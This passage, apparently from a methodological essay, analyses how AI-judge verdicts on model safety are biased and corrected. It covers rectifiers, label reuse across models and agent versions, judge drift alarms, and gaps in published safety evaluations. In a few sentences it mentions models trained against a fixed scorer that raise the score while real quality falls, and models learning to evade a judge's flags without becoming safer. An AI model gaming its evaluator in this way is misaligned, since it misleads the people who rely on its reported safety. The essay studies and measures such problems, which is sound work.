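Leaving out the ambiguous cases would make both the judge and the estimate look better than they are. An evaluator can instead compute the unsafe rate twice, counting the ambiguous cases first as safe and then as unsafe. If a random sample of 500 responses contains 5 clearly unsafe ones and 10 ambiguous ones, the estimates are 1% and 3%, with exact intervals of 0.3% to 2.3% and 1.7% to 4.9%. Labeling more responses would narrow both intervals but would not remove the gap between the estimates.

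## Human labels reused across models, attacks and judge versions

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator who has 500 of them will want to reuse them for the next model. The theorems justify this only if the judge errs in the same way on the new responses, but the audits found that judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the subject. Judge error is differential if its average differs between the models, attacks or groups that an evaluator compares. Differential error is the main danger in reusing labels, and collecting more of the same data often does nothing to reduce it.

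### One rectifier for two models

Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B. Let δ_A be the average of human label minus judge label over A's responses, and δ_B the same average for B. The expected judge rates are then θ_A − δ_A and θ_B − δ_B. To save labels, the evaluator pools the labelled responses from both models and computes a single rectifier, whose expected value δ̄ is a weighted average of δ_A and δ_B. The corrected estimates then have expected values θ_A − δ_A + δ̄ and θ_B − δ_B + δ̄. Subtracting the first from the second gives

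expected difference = (θ_B − θ_A) + (δ_A − δ_B)

Mozer derives this bias in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. The rectifier drops out of the estimated difference between the models, leaving only the difference between their raw judge rates. The comparison therefore doesn't use the human labels, and neither the number of labels nor their division between the models affects the bias.

In the following example, both models have an unsafe rate of 10% and the same number of labels, but their mean errors are −2 and +3 points.

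| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Expected judge rate | 12% | 7% | −5 points |
| After the pooled rectifier (+0.5 points) | 12.5% | 7.5% | −5 points |
| After separate rectifiers (−2 and +3 points) | 10% | 10% | 0 |

If four in five labels came from model A, the pooled rectifier would be −1 point and both estimates would fall, but B would still appear five points safer than A. With 10,000 judged responses per model, the 95% interval for the difference is about −5.8 to −4.2 points.

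Using a separate rectifier for each model removes the bias, because each rectifier estimates the judge's mean error on its own model, but it also makes the interval much wider. Suppose the judge flags 90% of A's unsafe responses and 3.3% of its safe ones, compared with 61% and 1% of B's, which gives the mean errors above. With 250 human labels per model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, compared with 0.4 for the pooled rectifier. It would be 2.7 with the human labels alone, so using the judge still reduces the standard error.

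Mozer also considers using human labels where they exist and judge labels everywhere else. With 250 of 10,000 responses per model labelled by humans, this method keeps 97.5% of the bias. If humans label a larger share of one model's responses than of the other's, the method creates a bias even when the judge has the same average error on both models.

The same algebra applies to attacks. An evaluator comparing eight attacks needs a rectifier for each, and 500 labels provide only about 60 per rectifier.

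### What each correction assumes stays the same

Error-rate correction seems suited to reused labels because it was designed for labels from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues list the assumptions that five estimators make about the labelled sample and the judged set. They then used their earlier simulated judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) and set the true rate at 50% in the judged set and between 25% and 75% in the labelled samples. The last column of this table follows from their formulas for a labelled sample with a rate of 25%.

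| Estimator | What must be the same in both sets | Expected estimate (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel | 60% |
| Human labels alone | The true rate | 25% |
| Untuned PPI | The average of human minus judge label | 40% |
| Judge rates reweighted by the truth behind each verdict | The unsafe share of flagged responses, and of passed ones | 32% |
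| Error-rate correction | Sensitivity and specificity | 50% |

In the simulation, only error-rate correction stayed unbiased when the true rates differed. But the simulation held sensitivity and specificity constant, which the correction assumes, so the result doesn't show that real judges meet that assumption.

The right choice also depends on how the labelled responses were selected. Selecting them by human label, to get enough unsafe ones, doesn't change the judge's error rates. Selecting them by judge label does change the error rates, but it preserves the share of unsafe responses within each verdict. With the earlier sample of 200 flagged and 200 passed responses, reweighting by verdict gives the correct 1%. Error-rate correction without weights gives about −75%, which software will truncate to zero, and untuned PPI gives about −36%.

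Tuned PPI has a related flaw when it uses one labelled sample for several models. It multiplies the difference in judge rates by the tuning weight λ (0.146 in the running example), which shrinks real differences almost to nothing. Fiedler proves that if the judge has the same error rates on every model, the only weight that gives the right answer is 1/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). With that weight, tuned PPI becomes error-rate correction.

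### When specificity falls on a new model

Suppose an evaluator measured a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.90 on an old model. On the new model, sensitivity is still 0.90 but specificity is 0.85, perhaps because the model discusses dangerous subjects at greater length while refusing. If 10% of its responses are unsafe, the expected judge rate is 0.09 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 22.5%. The old correction gives

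(0.225 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) ≈ 20.6%

which is about twice the truth and barely better than the raw rate. Reusing the old model's rectifier would have given 19%, if the old model's unsafe rate was also 10%. The method that tolerates a changed unsafe rate does slightly worse here because it divides the mistake by 0.85. Fiedler's general formula makes this visible:

bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / (old q₀ + old q₁ − 1)

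At low unsafe rates, the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on the judge's specificity. If the true rate is 1% and specificity falls from 95% to 94%, the old correction, which still assumes 95%, gives about 2.2%. An evaluator would struggle to notice this change, because detecting a one-point difference in specificity with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 human-labelled safe responses from each model. With that many labels, the evaluator could estimate the new model's unsafe rate directly, with a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points, and wouldn't need the old labels.

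Fiedler tested shared labels on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. The judge, Mistral Large, saw the reasoning but not the final choice, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
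|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error-rate correction, Qwen's labels for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error-rate correction, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge labelled 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning as correct but only 75% of Gemma's, so correcting Gemma's estimate with Qwen's labels made a bad estimate much worse. Fiedler recommends checking whether sensitivity plus specificity differs between the models, and in biology this check clearly detected the problem. In mathematics the check found no significant difference, yet the shared correction produced a wrong answer with high confidence. Sensitivity alone did differ significantly there (89% for Gemma and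 95% for Qwen).

Tuned PPI with separate labels did best, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but its interval for biology did not contain the true value. A second judge produced nearly the same wrong figure, which suggests that Fiedler's single random split of the questions partly caused the error.

### Successive versions of an agent

Developers most often reuse labels from one version of a system to the next. Jiapeng Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studied this with 35 coding agents on 250 software problems. Automated tests decided whether each agent's code solved the problem, and three AI judges gave verdicts from the code alone. A judge that accepts failed code makes the same kind of mistake as one that passes an unsafe response, although the study didn't test safety.

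The judges accepted failed code from the more capable agents more often, even on the same problems. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failed code averaged 0.82. The better half of the agents had false acceptance rates 21 to 26 points higher than the rest. The data are observational and don't show that capability itself causes these errors. If the pattern carries over to safety, though, human labels of a weak model's outputs would overstate the judge's accuracy on a strong one.

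Across 20 pairs of versions, the raw judge's estimate of the improvement was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's rate with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. As in Fiedler's formula, the correction divides the differential error by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This divisor was about 0.2 to 0.4 for a typical agent, so the division multiplied the error by roughly three to five. In about a quarter of the resampled datasets, the judge seemed no better than chance on the old version of at least one pair, which left the correction undefined.

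Raw judge comparisons were less misleading than one might expect from these errors. The judges' intervals never reversed a significant test result, but in 8 of 60 comparisons they indicated an improvement that the tests did not confirm. For instance, when one agent moved to a higher-effort configuration, its success rate fell by 0.4 points in the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two judges.

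Jiapeng Li recommends a paired audit, in which the evaluator obtains true labels for both versions on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the interval by only 5%. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has little difference to predict. The gain should be similarly small for two versions of a chatbot that fail on largely the same prompts.

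Other methods try to find or repair differential error before it affects the estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests, for each model, whether a shared calibration still gives the right average. In a coding experiment, two models failed the test, one of which was also the judge. Keeping them would have made the typical error two to three times as large. For the two models that passed, calibration with about 50 labels reduced the error by 18%. Such a test needs some labels from every new model, and when outcomes are rare, a pass is weak evidence unless there are many labels.

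*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's scores so they are about right on average within each of many overlapping groups, such as answers by models from the judge's own family. The adjustment reduced these group errors on benchmarks of paired answers. The guarantee covers groups whose errors follow from text features that the method can use. A new model with an unfamiliar style may well fall outside these groups, so it still needs its own rectifier.

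### Responses that the judge has selected

Developers also use judges to choose which responses users see. Suppose a system regenerates a response until the judge passes it. The judge's unsafe rate on the final responses is then zero by construction. In the running example, the rectifier from unfiltered responses is −4.85 points, so adding it to zero gives an unsafe rate of −4.85%. Error-rate correction gives −5.9%.

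The true rate depends on how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose the model always responds unsafely to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. If the judge's errors are independent between attempts, the judge will eventually pass an unsafe response to each of those prompts, after ten attempts on average. The final unsafe rate is then still 1%, the same as without the filter. If the system instead gave up on a prompt after the first flag, about 0.1% of the responses it sent would be unsafe.

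Selection can also bias judges that give scores. Suppose human harm scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge adds independent noise with the same distribution. The judge is unbiased on random responses, so the expected rectifier is zero. If an attacker generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest judge score, that score is about 3.5 on average, but the human score is only about 1.8, because on average half of the selected judge score is noise.

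The labelled sample therefore has to be drawn at random from the selected responses, after the selection. The rectifier then measures the judge's errors on those responses, and n is the number of them with human labels. The same applies when a developer tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best judge score.

Training against a judge is a stronger form of selection, and it continues with every update. Jiapeng Li cites earlier findings that optimising a model against a fixed scorer eventually lowers its real quality while the score keeps rising. Training on human feedback can also make people more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. The second problem is worse for evaluators because a rectifier treats human labels as the truth.

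### A judge that changes without notice

Mozer points out that companies sometimes update their models without telling users. If one version of the judge scored the labelled sample and a later version scored the judged set, the rectifier corrects for the earlier version's errors instead of the later version's. In the running example, if specificity fell from 95% to 93% between versions, the estimate would rise from 1% to about 3%.

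A change of judge is much cheaper to fix than a change of model, for which human labels generally can't be reused. Each human label describes a response, which a new judge doesn't change. As Fiedler notes, the evaluator can run the new judge on the stored labelled responses and compute a new rectifier without hiring raters. This works provided that nobody has tuned the new judge on those labels and the definition of "unsafe" is unchanged.

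In continuous monitoring, the evaluator first has to detect a change and find out whether the judge caused it. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled responses, called anchors, at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these old responses, so a shift in the gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge.

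One alarm monitors the anchors, and another monitors new responses for a drop in quality. Each works like a series of bets that a change has occurred. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, so large winnings are unlikely. The threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 10%, however often the team checks. The team attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm sounds before the quality alarm or within a set number of responses after it, and to the system otherwise.

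The experiments used human-rated chatbot answers and summaries, in streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scored at every fifth position, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored at every twentieth position, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

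A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the judge's scores, which also set off the quality alarm. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in all 120 on the summaries. The usual practice of repeating a significance test on recent data raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams where nothing had changed.

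Detecting the new judge version took a median of about 500 chatbot answers, during which an old rectifier would have been wrong. Re-scoring the labelled sample whenever the judge scores a new batch therefore seems safer than waiting for an alarm.

Anchors also can't detect when an unchanged judge makes more mistakes on a new model's responses because, as Jiapeng Li points out, they show that the judge is stable, not that it is right about new outputs. If a new model's responses mislead the judge into giving higher scores, Yitao Li's two alarms may not go off, because one monitors old responses and the other detects only falling scores.

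### Error rates known only within bounds

An evaluator with no labels for a new model may still be willing to say that the judge's error rates lie within certain limits. With f for the share of safe responses the judge wrongly flags, or 1 − q₀, the error-rate correction becomes

θ = (judge rate − f) / (q₁ − f)

When the judge rate is below q₁, θ falls as either f or q₁ rises. The lowest values of f and q₁ therefore give the highest possible unsafe rate, and their highest values give the lowest possible rate.

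| Judge rate | Limits on f | Limits on sensitivity | Possible unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 5% to 15% | 80% to 95% | 9.4% to 23.3% |
| 5.85% | 4% to 6% | 80% to 95% | 0% to 2.4% |

Even an unlimited number of judge labels would not narrow these ranges, and sampling error widens them. In the second row, the evaluator knows the judge's specificity to within one percentage point but still can't rule out an unsafe rate of zero or one more than twice the true 1%.

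Comparisons are easier if the evaluator assumes the unknown error rates are the same for both models. With the limits in the second row, a one-point difference in judge rates then corresponds to a true difference of 1.1 to 1.4 points in the same direction. Without that assumption, two models with overlapping ranges can't be ranked. The assumption is risky, though, given the evidence from Fiedler and Jiapeng Li.

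Shen and colleagues' constrained method fits the unsafe rate and the judge's error rates together within limits, and returns a single unsafe rate instead of a range. It needs human labels from the model under test, both to set the limits and to choose among the values they allow. If the evaluator borrowed the limits from an old model and had only judge labels for the new one, every unsafe rate in the table's ranges would fit the data equally well, and the estimate would depend on where the algorithm started. Shen and colleagues leave methods for transferring error rates between tasks to future work.

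They also prove that if an analyst fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the variance shrinks as both samples grow in proportion, but the bias remains. The method can therefore be more accurate than unconstrained estimation in small samples and less accurate in large ones. A given error in the false-flag rate f causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as the same error in sensitivity, or 99 times as much when 1% of responses are unsafe. With 500 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, setting f one percentage point too low raises the estimate in the running example by about 0.8 percentage points, while setting sensitivity one point too low raises it by less than 0.01. If evaluators can accurately measure only one error rate on a new model, the false-flag rate is the better one to measure.

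### Summary statistics released before a change

When a laboratory gives auditors synthetic conversations with the real totals X′X and X′y, those totals reflect the judge, model and users at the date of the release. If the laboratory then deploys a new model, X′y still contains verdicts on the old one, and further synthetic conversations won't update them. The totals also become outdated if a judge starts screening responses, because totals from unfiltered conversations don't describe what users then receive.

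If persistent users become more common but each kind of conversation is as risky as before, the overall unsafe rate rises. A correct logistic model keeps its coefficients, but a misspecified model's coefficients change because the best-fitting curve depends on which conversations are common. Retraining the generator on recent conversations while keeping the old totals would make the problem worse. The alignment step forces the new features back to their old averages and correlations, so the auditor couldn't use those to detect the change.

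A judge update after the release does not affect the finished total if the laboratory had already corrected X′y with human labels, because that total does not depend on the new judge. If the laboratory later adds verdicts from the new judge, it cannot keep the old correction and would first have to re-score the human-labelled conversations with the new judge.

Pooling several models in one release reintroduces Mozer's bias unless the features include an indicator for each model. With the indicators, the corrected X′y contains a separate rectifier for each model, and the auditor can compare the models' unsafe rates. To compare how the models respond to repeated requests, the auditor also needs the product of each indicator and the number of repeats. The laboratory must include these products before it computes the totals, and it needs enough human labels from every model to correct the totals.

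## What published safety evaluations report about their judges

Outside readers can correct a judge's unsafe rate only if the evaluator publishes which responses people labelled, how it chose them, and how often the judge was wrong about each model. Five recent evaluations, three from research papers and two from Anthropic's system cards, give some idea of what evaluators publish. Because they are a chosen set rather than a survey, they can't show how common any practice is.

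*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested four models on the same 90 prompts, repeating each prompt up to 100 times. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's September 2026 card includes a test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and its July 2026 card includes the test of political even-handedness.

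| Evaluation | Judge | Human check of the same responses | Judge's error rates for each model | Headline rate corrected | What the margin includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185 responses, one rater, extra unsafe outcomes | No, only agreement by language | No | Variation between requests |
| *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* | GPT-4o-mini | 100 random responses, no agreement rate | No | No | Variation between prompts |
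| Anthropic, harmful requests | Not named | Experts read transcripts, number not given | Not given | No correction mentioned | Not defined |
| Anthropic, political even-handedness | A Claude model, version not given | None mentioned | Not given | No correction mentioned | No margin in the text |
| Hu and colleagues | Not named in the main text | None mentioned in the main text | Not in the main text | No correction mentioned | Apparently the spread between attacks |

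Where they present their headline rates, none of the five evaluations corrects them with human labels or gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. Some details may appear elsewhere, because Hu and colleagues describe their implementation in appendices and Anthropic's September card refers readers to the July card for methodology.

### What the checks establish

Some evaluators rely on agreement that others measured. HarmBench and JailbreakBench include classifiers that their developers validated, so evaluators can use these classifiers and cite that validation. But the developers used responses from models other than the ones now being evaluated, and in the audits described earlier, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy varied widely with the responses tested.

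Another check is to compare the judge with a second judge. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, GPT-4o re-scored 250 of the responses that Claude had judged. Claude flagged 21 and GPT-4o flagged 19, and the paper concludes that the headline rates don't depend on one judge's calibration. However, the reported agreement of 95.2% means that the judges disagreed on 12 responses. Both flagged the same 14, Claude alone flagged 7, and GPT-4o alone flagged 5, so the totals were close even though the judges disagreed on many of the flagged responses. Even perfect agreement would not rule out mistakes that both judges make.

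The paper also has a human check, which is better evidence. One person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Kappa was 0.86 for unsafe responses, and at least 0.81 in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Agreement was good, but kappa doesn't distinguish false flags from missed cases, which affect the estimate very differently.

Suppose Claude flagged 60 of the 185 responses as unsafe and passed the other 125. Kappa would be 0.86 if its only errors were 11 false flags, and also if its only errors were passing 12 unsafe responses. Claude labelled about 10.9% of all 9,250 responses unsafe. The researchers presumably used its labels to find the extra unsafe outcomes, so an outsider estimating the overall unsafe rate would weight the flagged and passed responses by their shares of the full set. The estimate would be 8.9% in the first case and 19.4% in the second.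 The four counts behind the kappa would show which case is closer to the truth.

False flags matter even more for the paper's main finding, that 5.4% to 13.0% of requests, depending on the model, drew a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one of the four other wordings. Each request has four chances to produce a false flag. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses and its errors were independent, false flags alone would produce a figure of about 4%. The researchers checked for random variation by repeating the original wording five times for two of the models, and no request changed from safe to unsafe. But a judge that consistently misreads a certain kind of answer would also pass that test, and the paper acknowledges that the test can't detect judge errors that depend on the wording.

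*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports a smaller human check. It compared 100 random verdicts out of 72,620 with the rubric, but the paper doesn't say how many matched. Even if all 100 were right, the exact 95% interval for the judge's overall error rate would extend to 3.6%, which is higher than the 1.3% rate of harmful answers the judge recorded for GPT-OSS 20B. The paper recommends a further audit of borderline refusals and doesn't claim that the judge's labels are equivalent to those of human experts.

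None of these checks changes the estimate, whereas Bin Safi used weighted human labels to compute a new compliance rate.

### What the margins leave out

Both papers with human checks compute intervals by resampling whole requests or prompts, which is necessary when each has several answers. But these intervals don't account for errors in the verdicts.

The ± figures in the other evaluations are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 41.3% ± 28.3% for the untrained Llama 2 7B. The 28.3% seems to be the standard deviation between attacks, since the one category with a single condition has no ± figure. A reader could easily mistake it for a margin of error.

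In Anthropic's September card, the newest model, Claude Fable 5.1, responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests, and Claude Opus 5 to 96.34% (± 0.16%). The section doesn't explain why one margin is more than four times the other. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% (± 14%) of the time. A 95% interval from 50 independent conversations would have about the same margin, but the conversations in this test may not be independent. In the card's test of influence operations, for example, each of 16 scenarios produced ten conversations. If the correlation within a scenario were 0.3, those 160 conversations would give about as much precision as 43 independent ones.

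### Why evaluators rely on the judge alone

An AI judge costs very little. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* estimates that generating and judging 50 answers to each of 225 prompts costs $0.95 per model. A person spending one minute on each answer would need about 190 hours to read them. Hu and colleagues' main table covers 28 versions of four models, and its percentages are consistent with testing each version on 440 requests in 21 forms, or about 259,000 responses in total. Simple keyword rules would cost even less, but they work badly. One such rule in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* labelled less than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

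This is a good reason not to have people label every response, but it doesn't explain having no human labels at all. One person could read 500 responses in a little over eight hours. Labeling takes more time if every new model needs its own labels, particularly in seven languages, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared only ten weeks after the September card.

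Reading harmful text can also distress the raters. Anthropic says it already hires crowd workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing and has wellness standards for them. Sampling also limits their exposure. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 500 contains about five unsafe ones, and most of the others may be refusals. The prompts may still be unpleasant to read, and an evaluator might reasonably leave out the worst categories, as long as the reported rate excludes them too.

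A biased judge can be adequate for finding failures. Anthropic says it grades harmful requests conservatively to see a wider variety of potential failure modes, and its policy experts then read transcripts, so false flags only add to their reading time. But if the same verdicts are also used to calculate the headline failure rate, they will probably overstate it.

Ranking models is another use that can tolerate bias. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models,

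difference in judge rates = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true difference

so any judge that is better than chance ranks them correctly, given enough responses. For the judge in the running example, the multiplier is 0.85.

How much protection this gives depends on the size of the difference. Hu and colleagues found that adding safety examples to one kind of training reduced Llama 2 7B's average attack success rate from 28.5% to 7.6%. The judge's error rates would have to differ greatly between the two versions to produce that gap. But on Llama 3.1 8B, their new method scored 0.81% and the standard one 1.00%, or about 75 and 92 flagged responses out of 9,240. A difference of 0.2 percentage points between the methods in how often the judge wrongly flags safe responses would be enough to reverse the order. On Llama 2 7B, the new method's advantage was much larger, 3.4% against 9.1%. Both methods also train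 on examples that an AI judge had scored. If a similar judge measured the results, the models may have learnt to avoid the responses it flags but not the harmful ones it misses.

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 raises the same difficulty. Most of the 1.7-point gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. If human raters would have passed a good share of these answers, part of the gap is differential judge error, because Fable 5.1 writes more answers of the kind the grader flags too readily.

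A correct ranking also gives little information about the size of a difference. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares two models under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that avoid an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
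| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma fails more often than GPT-OSS every time, but the ratio of their failure rates varies more than fourfold. A constant judge error can distort that ratio just as much. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers from both models and missed no failures, the corrected ratio in the first row would be about 17. The paper also predicts about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These predictions depend on the absolute failure rates, so even a constant bias would make them wrong.

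### What evaluators would need to release

An outsider could compute valid intervals from a short release that contains no prompts or responses:

1. The rule by which the evaluator chose responses for human labelling, with the selection probability for each group of responses.
2. For each model, the number of responses in the judged set and the number flagged. For each group in the labelled sample, the release also needs the four counts that cross the human label with the judge label.
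3. The same counts for each prompt, under an anonymous number, if the evaluator collected several answers or wordings per prompt.
4. The judge's exact version, instructions and threshold, and whether anyone tuned it on the labelled responses. The raters' instructions and the rule for combining their labels belong here too.
5. For readers who want to study features such as language or length, X′X and the corrected X′y for each model, with an estimate of the variance of the correction.

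The first two items are enough to estimate an overall rate if each response comes from a different prompt. In the earlier design, raters read 200 of the 585 flagged responses and 300 of the 9,415 passed ones. If they find 31 unsafe responses, all of them flagged, the estimated unsafe rate is about 0.9%. The exact 97.5% intervals for the unsafe share are 10.2% to 22.1% among flagged responses and 0% to 1.45% among passed ones. Weighting these limits by each group's share of the pool (5.85% and 94.15%) gives an overall interval of 0.6% to 2.7%. Each group's interval misses the true share at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined interval has at least 95% coverage.

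The counts in this example are a small version of X′X and X′y. If the only features are a constant and the judge label, X′X for the labelled sample contains the number of responses (500) and the number of flags (200). X′y contains the number of unsafe responses and the number of unsafe responses that were flagged, which are both 31 here. More features let readers ask more questions but increase the risk of exposing individual conversations.

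The judge's version matters because evaluations change between reports. The July card reports that Claude Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of conversations about suicide and self-harm on Anthropic's consumer site, while the September card reports 100%. The September card attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates". With so few conversations, chance could explain this difference, but readers can't tell whether the prompts, the rubric or the grader changed.

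Parts of this release already exist. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* gives the judge's dated version, settings and full instructions. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* includes a promise to release the labels that both AI judges gave to individual responses. Adding the 185 human labels and their selection probabilities would let readers calculate a corrected rate, although 185 labels across five models would leave wide intervals for each. Anthropic's experts already read transcripts from every policy area. The company could draw a random sample of those transcripts, ask the experts for a verdict on each, and publish the counts.
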